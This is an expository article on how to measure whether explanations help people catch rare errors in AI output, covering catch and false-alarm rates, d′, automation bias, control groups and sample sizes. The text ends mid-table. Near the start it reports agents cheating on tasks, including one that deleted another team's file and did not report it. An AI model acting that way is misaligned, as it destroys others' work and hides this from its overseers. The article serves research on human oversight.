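# Measuring whether explanations help people catch rare model errors

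## What the study must measure, and why overall accuracy hides it

People check much of what AI models produce before anyone uses it. A programmer reads a model's code, or a doctor reads its suggested diagnosis, and then accepts or rejects it. This works only if the person notices when the model is wrong. Researchers have tried to help by showing reviewers an explanation beside the output, meaning any material that might make its faults easier to see. When a model is nearly always right, it is hard to measure whether explanations help, because an ordinary sample of its outputs contains few errors.

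Some failures are already very rare. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that appeared in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that was told to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models tested, in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Someone who read the logs of Astra's runs and approved every one would be right 99.2% of the time. Counts like these also depend on someone spotting the failures. The British government's AI Security Institute counts cheating in its own tests with an automated monitor and treats the totals as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

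Suppose programmers at a software company review 10,000 pieces of model-written code, one at a time. Of these, 100 (1%) have a bug and 9,900 are fine.

The study must define "wrong" before it starts. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews from a language model. The developers found more low-severity issues than before but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time and felt no more confident. If the experimenters had counted all issues together, the model's reviews would have looked like a success. In the running example, code is wrong if it has a bug serious enough that the company would want to stop it.

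An explanation of such code can take several forms. A rationale explains why the code does what the programmer asked for. A critique points to a specific flaw, such as a loop that stops one item early. Opposing arguments present a case for accepting the code alongside a case for rejecting it. Highlighted evidence marks the lines or test results that are relevant to the decision. Some tools also turn the numerical activity inside a model into sentences, which a reviewer can read for signs that something went wrong while the model was writing.

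These forms differ in how much work they take to check, which seems to matter a good deal. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports experiments in which online workers solved mazes with the help of an AI that sometimes proposed the wrong exit. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce how often people accepted wrong answers, because following the directions took as much work as solving the maze. A picture of the route helped on hard mazes if it clearly showed where the path ran through a wall. No explanation made a difference on easy mazes.

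### The four possible outcomes

Each review ends in one of four ways. The table shows the counts for a reviewer, or group of reviewers, who rejects 45 of the 100 wrong pieces and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is wrong | 45 (caught errors) | 55 (missed errors) | 100 |
| Code is correct | 495 (false alarms) | 9,405 (correct acceptances) | 9,900 |
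| Total | 540 | 9,460 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, here 45 out of 100, or 45%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Error prevalence is the share of all outputs that are wrong, here 1%, and it describes the batch of code rather than the reviewer. Psychologists have long used the same table for yes-or-no tasks, and they call the catch rate the "hit rate". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together fully describe performance on such a task.

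The left-hand column holds a surprise. Of the 540 rejections, only 45 fall on code that is really wrong, which is about 8%. Eleven rejections in every twelve are mistakes, although this reviewer turns away just one correct piece in twenty. The cause is the sheer number of correct pieces. Give the same reviewer a batch in which half the code is wrong, keep both rates as they are, and 90% of the rejections are right. (In practice the rates may well move too, since rarity can affect how closely people look.)

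### What rare errors do to accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, counting both rejections of wrong code and acceptances of correct code. In the table, it is (45 + 9,405) / 10,000, or 94.5%.

If 100 of 10,000 pieces of code contain bugs, a reviewer who accepts everything unread is 99% accurate. This is the deference baseline, the accuracy anyone can reach by trusting the model completely, and it always equals one minus the error prevalence. A reviewer who catches 45 of the bugs but raises 495 false alarms is 94.5% accurate, 4.5 points below the baseline. To beat the baseline, a reviewer must have more catches than false alarms. With 45 catches, that means fewer than 45 false alarms among the 9,900 correct pieces, a false-alarm rate under 0.5%.

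The same arithmetic governs any comparison between reviewers with an explanation and reviewers without one. Write p for error prevalence. Then

change in accuracy = p × (change in catch rate) − (1 − p) × (change in false-alarm rate)

Suppose an explanation raises the catch rate from 27% to 45% without changing the false alarm rate. (Both catch rates come from a real experiment, discussed with the evidence on planted and natural errors.) Reviewers now catch two-thirds more of the bugs, but accuracy rises by only 0.01 × 18 percentage points, or 0.18 points, from 94.32% to 94.50%.

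A slight rise in false alarms would cancel that gain. Overall accuracy would stay the same if 18 extra false alarms accompanied the 18 extra catches, and 18 more false alarms among 9,900 correct pieces would raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 5.2%. A study that reported only accuracy would then show no effect.

Overall accuracy treats a missed bug and a needless rejection of good code as equally harmful, an assumption few software companies would accept. The reviewer in the table prevents 45 bugs but makes 495 needless rejections, or 11 per bug. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, the review is worth having if a missed bug does more than 11 times the harm of a needless rejection. A missed bug in code that handles payments easily does that much harm, but one in a throwaway script may not. Researchers will rarely know the right ratio for every reader, so they have good reason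 to report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

Reporting only the catch rate would be no better, since a reviewer can reach 100% by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, points out that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It proposes including true but surprising statements alongside the false ones and scoring whether people avoid flagging the true ones. For code review, the equivalent would be correct code that looks odd.

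An explanation can therefore raise the catch rate in two ways. It may help reviewers tell wrong code from correct code, or it may just make them more willing to reject code of either kind. Signal detection theory separates these effects. In this theory, each piece of code looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong code looks more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap because some bugs are invisible at a glance and some correct code looks strange. The reviewer rejects any code that looks more suspicious than a certain level, called the criterion. Discrimination is how well separated the two groups are in the reviewer's perception, wherever the criterion is set.

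The standard measure of discrimination is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong code from correct code. A d′ of 1 means the average wrong piece looks one standard deviation more suspicious than the average correct piece.

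The criterion also has a formula, c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A positive c means caution about saying yes, which in code review means reluctance to reject. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies both formulas to how language models decide when to act, uses the same sign convention. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.

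In the next table two different explanations raise the catch rate by the same 18 points.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Share of rejections that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0% | 0% | 99.0% | none made | 0 |
| No explanation | 27% | 5% | 94.3% | 5% | 1.03 |
| Explanation that sharpens discrimination | 45% | 5% | 94.5% | 8% | 1.52 |
| Explanation that only adds suspicion | 45% | 12% | 87.2% | 4% | 1.03 |

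In the bottom row, the reviewers are no better at telling wrong code from correct code. They are only more willing to reject code, with their criterion c falling from 1.13 to 0.64. They reject about 730 more correct pieces and catch 18 more bugs, which is about 40 needless rejections per extra bug. A general warning to be careful might have had the same effect. The top row has the best accuracy in the table despite a d′ of zero, which means its reviewers cannot tell wrong code from correct code at all.

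A reviewer's d′ can be converted into how often they would pick out the wrong piece if shown one wrong piece and one correct piece side by side. By a formula that Stanislaw and Todorov give, a d′ of 1.03 corresponds to picking correctly about 77% of the time, and 1.52 to about 86%.

Other fields have learned from their own mistakes to separate how well people can detect a problem from how much evidence they need before reporting one. Stanislaw and Todorov recount how radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that colleagues read the same X-ray differently, partly because some needed less evidence than others before calling an image abnormal. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they start to require more evidence before calling an item faulty. A remedy for that would not help inspectors whose eyesight had got worse.

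Theory does not settle whether explanations will change an overseer's ability to tell good work from bad (d′) or their readiness to reject it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models rather than people as overseers, starts from two rival hypotheses about elaborate explanations of how a recommendation was reached. One is that apparent rigour makes the overseer less vigilant, so d′ falls and errors go uncaught. The other is that each additional step gives the overseer something else to doubt, so it rejects more sound work but is no worse at telling good from bad. Neither the catch rate nor accuracy is enough on its own to show which hypothesis is right.

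The measure is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both wrong and correct code, and the two curves have the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width "particularly suspect". Accept-or-reject decisions are not enough to test these assumptions, but researchers can test them by asking for graded answers, such as a rating from "certainly fine" to "certainly wrong", which in effect show how the same reviewer would have done under several criteria.

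Rare errors also make the formula hard to apply. A programmer who reviews 200 pieces at 1% prevalence will meet about two bugs, so the catch rate will usually be 0%, 50% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of wrong pieces, and does the same for false alarms. Two catches out of two become 2.5 out of 3, or 83%, and none out of two becomes 17%. The formula then gives a finite result, but with only two bugs that result depends about as much on the correction as on the reviewer's performance.

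### Automation bias

The reviewer who accepts everything is an extreme case of automation bias, the common tendency to let an automated system's output stand in for one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it, and a commission error when they follow the system's bad advice.

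Explanations can cause both omission and commission errors. When a critique lists three small flaws but leaves out the serious bug, people are more likely to miss the bug (an omission error), which lowers the catch rate. People are also more likely to report a flaw the code does not have if the critique describes it (a commission error), which raises the false-alarm rate.

The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,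 accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Wrong suggestions were far more common in this experiment than in the code example, so the size of the drop may not carry over, but expertise alone seems unlikely to protect a reviewer.

Overall accuracy can hide a large increase in human errors on the rare cases a model gets wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when the alerts were correct and raised them by 86.6% when they were not. Suppose those percentages held for a system that is right 99 times in 100, and that the cases it gets right and wrong are equally difficult. Total errors would still fall by about 57%. That is less than two points below the reduction from a system that is always right, so the harm from the incorrect alerts would be hard to see in the total.

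*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites recent evidence that visual or written rationales do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation. Reviewers who read such a rationale could catch fewer errors than they would with no explanation.

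## Choosing what to compare an explanation with

To show that an explanation helps, researchers need a comparison group that does the same task without it. What that group sees affects the result, because an explanation usually comes with the model's answer, may hint at the model's confidence, and makes people spend longer on the case. Each of these could change a decision even if the explanation itself were worthless.

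The table lists the groups a study might include. In this example, participants decide whether a circuit board is defective, with advice from a model.

| What people see | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| The board only | Measures how well people do without the model |
| The board and the model's answer | Shows the effect of the answer, including any habit of copying it |
| The answer and a confidence score | Shows whether knowing how sure the model is would do as well as an explanation |
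| The answer and an explanation | Compared with the answer alone, shows everything the explanation changes |
| The answer alone, with as much time as the explanation takes | Shows whether people gain just from looking for longer |
| The answer and an uninformative explanation of equal length | Shows whether the content matters, or only the presence of an explanation |

In the code example, the model's answer is the code itself, so people in a group without the answer would have to write the code themselves. A company rarely needs to know how well they would do, so the natural baseline is code with no explanation.

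Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, used three of these groups. They asked 430 online workers with no inspection experience to judge images of 200 circuit boards from a Siemens factory, 28 of them defective. Everyone could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw a model's quality score from 0 to 100, and a third saw the score plus a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the model detected possible faults. Workers found 53.6% of the defects with no model, 66.4% with the score, and 77.7% with the score and the heatmap. Without the score-only group, the heatmap would have appeared to add 24 percentage points, when more than half of that gain came from the score.

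A confidence score is easy to produce, so an explanation ought to help people more than that score does. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022), a review of experiments on AI advice, describes three tasks on which people with explanations did better than both unaided people and the model. On all three, people who saw only the answer and a confidence score also did better than both.

An explanation can be compared with an uninformative one, which serves as a placebo. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (uncertainty range 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The ranges overlap, so most of the benefit may have had nothing to do with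 which words were highlighted. People were poor at this task on their own, and perhaps any sign of machine analysis made them follow the model more. For a written explanation of code, a placebo could be a paragraph of the same length that restates what the programmer asked for.

Equal time matters because explanations take time to read. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), people took 36.0 seconds per chest X-ray with the model's suggestion alone and 42.8 seconds when a written explanation came with it. They might notice more just from looking at the X-ray for about seven more seconds. An equal-time group would get those seconds without the explanation. Explanations don't always add time, though. Siemens factory workers who did the circuit-board task spent about five seconds per board with or without the heatmap.

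### Separating the cases the model got right

A study should report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers, whichever groups it compares. Kayser and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 X-rays each, 20 with the model's suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Across all the images, the four conditions did not differ significantly.

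The average hid two opposite effects. When the suggestion was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two together. When the suggestion was right but its explanation was relatively poor, people were about 6 points more accurate with the written explanation than with either alternative. Both effects arose because written explanations made people agree with the model more.

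Senoner and colleagues published enough data to separate the cases in the same way. In the next table, overruling the model's prediction counts as a rejection. The d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Group | Catch rate: score only → with heatmap | False-alarm rate: score only → with heatmap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, circuit boards | 65.8% → 79.1% | 7.1% → 4.8% | 1.9 → 2.5 |
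| Factory workers, circuit boards | 86.4% → 96.9% | 6.5% → 1.4% | 2.6 → 4.1 |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 57.7% → 50.8% | 27.6% → 17.9% | 0.8 → 0.9 |

On the circuit boards, the heatmap clearly improved discrimination. Both groups caught more of the model's mistakes while rejecting fewer of its correct predictions. As Senoner and colleagues report, heatmaps also raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions) from 79.1% to 83.8%. But the radiologists overruled fewer of the model's errors than without heatmaps, and their discrimination barely changed. Most of the improvement came from a greater willingness to accept the predictions of a model that was usually right.

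All these catch rates are based on very few errors. The model's published detection rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The radiologists' seven-point drop could be due to one unusual image.

Fok and Weld object to grading people by whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model is right 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure is sensible to accept the model's answer, even on the one occasion in 100,000 when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would rather judge whether people rely on whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This is a fair objection to blaming an individual reviewer for a missed error. It is a weaker objection to comparing groups, because both groups face the same wrong outputs and a software company wants to know which group lets fewer through. By Fok and Weld's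 standard, a reviewer who accepted everything from a model more accurate than themselves might be doing nothing wrong, even though they would catch none of its rare errors.

### When the explanation is wrong too

An explanation can be accurate or inaccurate whether the answer it accompanies is right or wrong. For example, a good description of a shadow on the lung can support the wrong diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was medically correct. When a wrong suggestion came with a largely correct written explanation, people were about 10 points more likely to agree with it than if they had seen no explanation. Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when their quality did not match that of the suggestion.

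Asking people which explanations they find useful would not have revealed this. The participants liked written explanations best. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

In this research, "correct" can also mean that an explanation matches what really drove the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied correctness in this sense in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Their 200 participants saw line graphs with highlighted stretches that overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part a simulated model was using, and then predicted the model's decisions. People predicted less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small inaccuracies may therefore do little damage. However, the experiment measured only how well people predicted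 the model's decisions, which is a different skill from noticing when a decision is wrong. An experiment by Morrison and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues summarise, is more relevant to catching errors. In that experiment, incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds with a model's help, especially if they were not experts.

A study of rare errors should record whether each explanation was sound as well as whether each answer was right. Otherwise its results may depend on how many misleading explanations happened to be in the sample.

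### Time and incentives

People may not read the explanation at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw a model's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the model's advice.

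The hidden instruction was in the easiest case of the set, where everyone's own first answer already matched the model's, so the 87% probably overstates how often people skip explanations. It does fit a wider pattern, in which participants spent a little over half as long on the model's advice when it agreed with their first answer as when it did not. This makes rare errors harder to catch. If a programmer misses a bug at first and the model also judges the code to be fine, the programmer gives the explanation the least attention when they most need it to find the bug.

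Recording time is necessary, but it cannot replace an equal-time group. In Spillner and colleagues' data, final answers were right 75.1% of the time when people took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than twenty. People take longer on hard cases, where they are also more often wrong, so the extra time itself probably did not make anyone less accurate. To learn what extra time does, researchers have to assign it at random.

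Pay can also change how readily people reject something. Senoner and colleagues offered the online workers a bonus of up to $3 in proportion to the defects they labelled correctly, which by itself encourages people to label more items as defective. Both groups had the same bonus and false alarms fell with the heatmap, so the bonus does not explain the result. The Siemens workers got only their usual wages. When errors are rare, a bonus for overall accuracy would instead encourage people to accept too much. In the code example, most reviewers would earn more by accepting everything unread.

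Rules for excluding participants need the same care. Senoner and colleagues removed anyone who approved every board, reasoning that they were not doing the task. But approving everything is one of the outcomes of interest in a study of overreliance. When they reran the analysis of the factory workers with nobody excluded, the heatmap's effect on defects found hardly changed (11.6 points instead of 11.0).

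### Making the answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld suggest why so many explanations fail. A person who sees only a model's answer can either trust it or solve the problem again. Trusting it gives the model's accuracy and solving it again gives the person's own, so neither is more accurate than the better of the model and the person working alone. An explanation improves on this only if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out. In the maze experiments, pictures of the route made checking easier on hard mazes. With such a picture, people can accept the good answers quickly and save their effort for the bad ones.

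Most explanations instead show what influenced the model. Fok and Weld see two ways these can mislead people. The model may make a mistake for a plausible reason, so the explanation reassures people and they miss the error. Or the model may be right while its explanation looks wrong, so a careful reader raises a false alarm. Fok and Weld think it matters little whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning faithfully, as long as it lets people check the answer.

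Whether an explanation lets people verify an answer depends on the question as well as the format. People can use highlighted text to verify the answer to a factual question if the text comes from a trusted source and contains the answer, but they cannot use highlighting to verify whether a product review is favourable. Showing one route does not help people verify which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

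Even in a maze, the check works in only one direction. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route may still lead out. In code review, a failing test can expose a bug, but a passing test doesn't rule out other bugs. This asymmetry is tolerable for someone looking for errors, who mainly needs evidence that an output is wrong and that is easy to get.

The evidence for the argument is a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. On eight of them, people with explanations outperformed both unaided people and the model. On three of those eight, people did just as well with a confidence score, and on the other five, the explanation allowed people to check the answer. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known, so the pattern needs testing on new cases.

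Fok and Weld expect heatmaps to fail because they show where the model was looking. But in the circuit-board experiment, people also had a picture of a faultless board. The heatmap showed them which spot to compare, which takes a second or two. Radiologists had no such picture, because healthy chests differ from one another, and their catch rate did not rise. Both results fit Fok and Weld's argument, although the experiments also differed in their participants, pay and models.

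Even after improving, the non-experts were not useful as a check on the model. They found 77.7% of the defects, while the model alone found 92.9%. Their decisions were right roughly 95% of the time, but would have been right about 97.5% of the time if they had followed every prediction. The factory workers, who averaged 13.8 years of experience, did better. With heatmaps, 73% of them beat the model on balanced accuracy. Checking the model with little effort seems to require knowing what a fault looks like.

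Guo and colleagues dispute that an explanation must be checkable to be useful. A warning that the model does badly on a certain type of case doesn't help people verify an answer, but it could prompt them to use their own knowledge. The random highlighting is also a problem for Fok and Weld's argument, since it raised accuracy without making anything easier to check. Part of the disagreement is about the goal. If people are worse than the model, anything that makes them defer to it will raise their accuracy, and Fok and Weld accept that explanations often do this. But people never catch an error by deferring to the model, so Fok and Weld's argument holds up well for rare errors, provided it allows for warnings that show people where to look.

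### Earlier and newer results

The main summary of earlier work is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on decisions made with AI help. Roughly half the results involved an explanation. According to Guo and colleagues, explanations did not significantly improve decisions. Because this is an average over many tasks, a few explanations could still work well, as may have happened with the circuit boards, but researchers should not expect just any explanation to help.

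More recently, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, had low confidence. The questions covered science, long documents, fact-finding and spotting deceptive AI assistants. One group answered unaided, and a second group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The analysis covers 122 questions, of which the model had answered 46 correctly and 76 wrongly.

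| | Unaided | With two suggested answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points |
| All questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 9.9 points |

The overall gain brought people level with the model's 37.7%, but they gained most where the model was already right. Their 5.3-point gain on the model's errors could be chance, since the 95% range runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions in 61% of their judgements. This figure slightly exaggerates the harm, because the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct, and 22% of the adopted answers were right. When people rejected the suggestions, they were right 29% of the time.

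Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's answers leads to overreliance, but their evidence is only suggestive. The two gains differ by about 12 points, and treating the two sets of questions as independent gives a 95% range from roughly −2 to 26. The design also cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. No group saw the two answers without explanations, and the supposedly unaided people could consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them entirely.

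*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested answers that came with a confidence score but no explanation. Each of the 373 participants read ten written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, and half of the accounts were lies. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector, on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true, and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for about half the participants.

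The researchers scored the detector and the people using it by how often a randomly chosen true account would get a more trusting rating than a randomly chosen lie, counting ties as half. The detector scored 0.90 and the people scored 0.76. These scores are not percentages of correct answers. People would have done much better by copying the detector. They were especially resistant when it judged an account a lie, moving an average of 19 points towards "true" on a 100-point scale, compared with 5 points the other way when it judged an account true. They moved further towards "true" when the detector was more confident that an account was a lie.

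The experimenters assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one, and the scores could not have helped anyone spot the detector's mistakes. The result therefore doesn't show that confidence scores backfire in general. Real scores can be just as unhelpful, though. On the questions about deceptive AI assistants, Xu and colleagues found that the model's confidence gave almost no indication of whether it was right. Before using a confidence score as a comparison, researchers should check that it is lower on the model's errors than on its correct answers.

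### Estimating the possible gain in advance

Much of this disappointment might be predictable. Guo and colleagues propose working out how much an explanation could help before running the main study. They note that an explanation computed from the case and the model's answer adds no information to them, so a perfect reasoner who had read the code would learn nothing from it. Such an explanation can help people only because they don't extract everything from the case and the answer on their own.

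The method compares the scores that an ideal decision-maker could reach with different information. This imaginary person knows how often each combination of signs goes with an error and always takes the best action. Three differences matter:

- The **theoretic value** is the best score with full information about each case, minus the best score from treating every case alike. It limits what any explanation could achieve.
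- The **human-complementary value** is the best score with full information, minus the best score using only the decisions that people make without an explanation. It measures what people are still missing.
- The **behavioural value** is people's actual score with the explanation, minus their actual score without it. Only the main study can measure this.

The choice of score is critical when errors are rare. In the code example, treating every case alike means accepting everything. This is the deference baseline, and it is 99% accurate. If the score is accuracy, the theoretic value of any explanation is at most one percentage point, and under the method, the study would not be worth running. The company presumably considers bugs more important than that. Suppose it considers a missed bug as bad as 50 needless rejections. Accepting all 10,000 pieces then misses 100 bugs and gives a loss of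 100 × 50, or 5,000 units.

The pilot study comes next. Programmers review code whose correctness the researchers already know, with no explanations. Say they would catch 27 of the 100 bugs and reject 495 correct pieces, for a cost of 73 × 50 + 495, or 4,145. The researchers then run two candidate tools on the same code, without showing anyone the output. Each tool reports a flaw in 40 of the buggy pieces and 99 of the correct ones, so on their own they are equally good. But 25 of the 40 bugs that tool A finds are ones the programmers had caught anyway, against only 5 of the 40 for tool B. (With either tool, programmers had already rejected 5 of the 99 correct pieces.)

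| Information available | Best rule | Missed bugs | Needless rejections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Programmers' decisions | Follow the programmers | 73 | 495 | 4,145 |
| Decisions and tool A | Reject what the tool reports | 60 | 99 | 3,099 |
| Decisions and tool B | Reject what either the programmers or the tool would reject | 38 | 589 | 2,489 |

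Tool B could save 1,656 units and tool A only 1,046, because tool B finds bugs that programmers miss. If the budget allows one main study, it should test tool B. If a tool reported only bugs that programmers already caught and raised at least as many false alarms as they do, the pilot would show that the tool could add little before anyone recruited a second group.

These savings assume ideal use of the tools, and real programmers may ignore a correct report or believe a false one. Written explanations also need simplifying before the calculation, because if every explanation is unique, a computer can match each one to its outcome and the predicted benefit will look perfect. Guo and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar cases and testing the groups on data they had set aside.

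So far the method has mostly explained results that were already known. Guo and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, and found that the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already tell. The measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. On the hotel reviews, where people knew little to begin with, the explanations had more to add and accuracy rose. Publishing the prediction before the main study begins would be a stricter test. The pilot is harder to run for rare errors, because 500 ordinary pieces of code would contain only about five bugs, too few to tell tool A from tool B.

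## Working out how many errors and reviewers are needed

Only judgements of wrong outputs help estimate the catch rate, where a judgement is one reviewer's decision on one output. If a programmer reviews 1,000 pieces of code and ten have bugs, the estimate is based on ten judgements, and reviewing another 1,000 correct pieces would not make it more certain. Researchers therefore first decide how many judgements of wrong outputs they need, then work out how many outputs people must review to get them.

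Researchers usually aim for 80% statistical power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

### The basic calculation

Suppose one group of programmers reviews code with critiques, another reviews code without them, and every judgement is independent of the others. The number of judgements of wrong code needed in each condition is about

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

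- p₁ is the catch rate without the explanation and p₂ is the catch rate with it.
- zα sets how often the test may raise a false alarm of its own. At the 5% level it is 1.96, which means that a useless explanation would still produce a "significant" difference in 5% of studies.
- zβ sets the power. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.
- The terms p(1 − p) measure how much the judgements in each condition vary by chance.

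For a rise from 27% to 45%, (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the square bracket is 0.4446 and the squared difference is 0.0324. The answer is 108 judgements of wrong code per condition. (A common variant, used in *Sensitivity, Specificity, Predictive Values, and Accuracy of Three Diagnostic Tests*, averages the two rates in part of the calculation and gives 111.)

After using the formula to find how many errors they need, researchers divide that number by the error prevalence to get the total number of cases. Doctors do the same when they plan studies of diagnostic tests. For *What is the significance of a new breast mass in women*, the researchers needed 73 patients with cancer and expected 20% of referred patients to have it, so they planned for 365 patients. If 1% of pieces of code have bugs, a study that needs 108 buggy pieces would need 10,800 pieces in total.

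| Error prevalence | Items to review per condition | Hours per condition, at 50 minutes an item |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,800 | 9,000 |
| 5% | 2,160 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 1,080 | 900 |
| 50% | 216 | 180 |

The 50-minute figure comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), in which contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one piece of model-written code. People who only have to accept or reject might be faster. At 50 minutes per review, the two conditions together would take one person roughly ten years of full-time work at 1% prevalence, but nine weeks at 50%. Few research budgets could cover ten years of reviewing, so researchers raise the share of errors artificially.

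The required sample also depends heavily on the size of the gain. The rates of 27% and 45% come from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), in which people looked for flaws that writers had deliberately put into summaries. Each rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 points. If it is 9 points instead of 18, a study needs 415 judgements of wrong outputs per condition, nearly four times as many. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) advises starting from the smallest effect that would matter in practice and revising the plan if the required sample isn't feasible. This is safer than assuming the gain will match an earlier study's result.

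### Several judgements from one reviewer

The 108 judgements are unlikely to come from 108 people. If each programmer judges ten bugs, the ten judgements share that programmer's skill, care and habits, so together they are worth less than ten judgements from ten people. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of wrong outputs each reviewer judges, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two judgements by the same reviewer. A ρ of 0 means reviewers are interchangeable. When the average catch rate is 27%, a ρ of 0.1 means that reviewers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

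With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The study now needs about 205 judgements of wrong code per condition, or 21 programmers who each review ten bugs. At 50% prevalence, that takes about 340 hours of work per condition instead of 180. At 1% prevalence, each programmer would have to review 1,000 pieces of code to see ten bugs.

Each extra bug given to a programmer adds less information than the last. One person's judgements never count for more than 1/ρ independent judgements, which is ten in this case, so the study needs at least 11 programmers per condition no matter how many bugs each one judges. The correction assumes that each person works in only one condition.

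### Why more reviewers cannot make up for too few errors

Bugs also differ. Suppose a critique names the real bug in a third of cases. The catch rate for those bugs rises from 27% to 81%, and the rate for the rest stays at 27%. The average gain is 18 points, as in the running example.

Suppose the researchers have only five distinct bugs and show them to hundreds of programmers. There is a 13% chance that the critiques name none of the five, in which case the study would find no benefit however many programmers took part. The critiques could also happen to name four, which would make them look far better than they are. Adding programmers makes the estimate for these five bugs more precise, but it doesn't show how well the critiques would work on other bugs.

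The table gives the power of such a study if it had unlimited reviewers and tested whether the average gain across bugs differs from zero.

| Distinct errors | Highest possible power |
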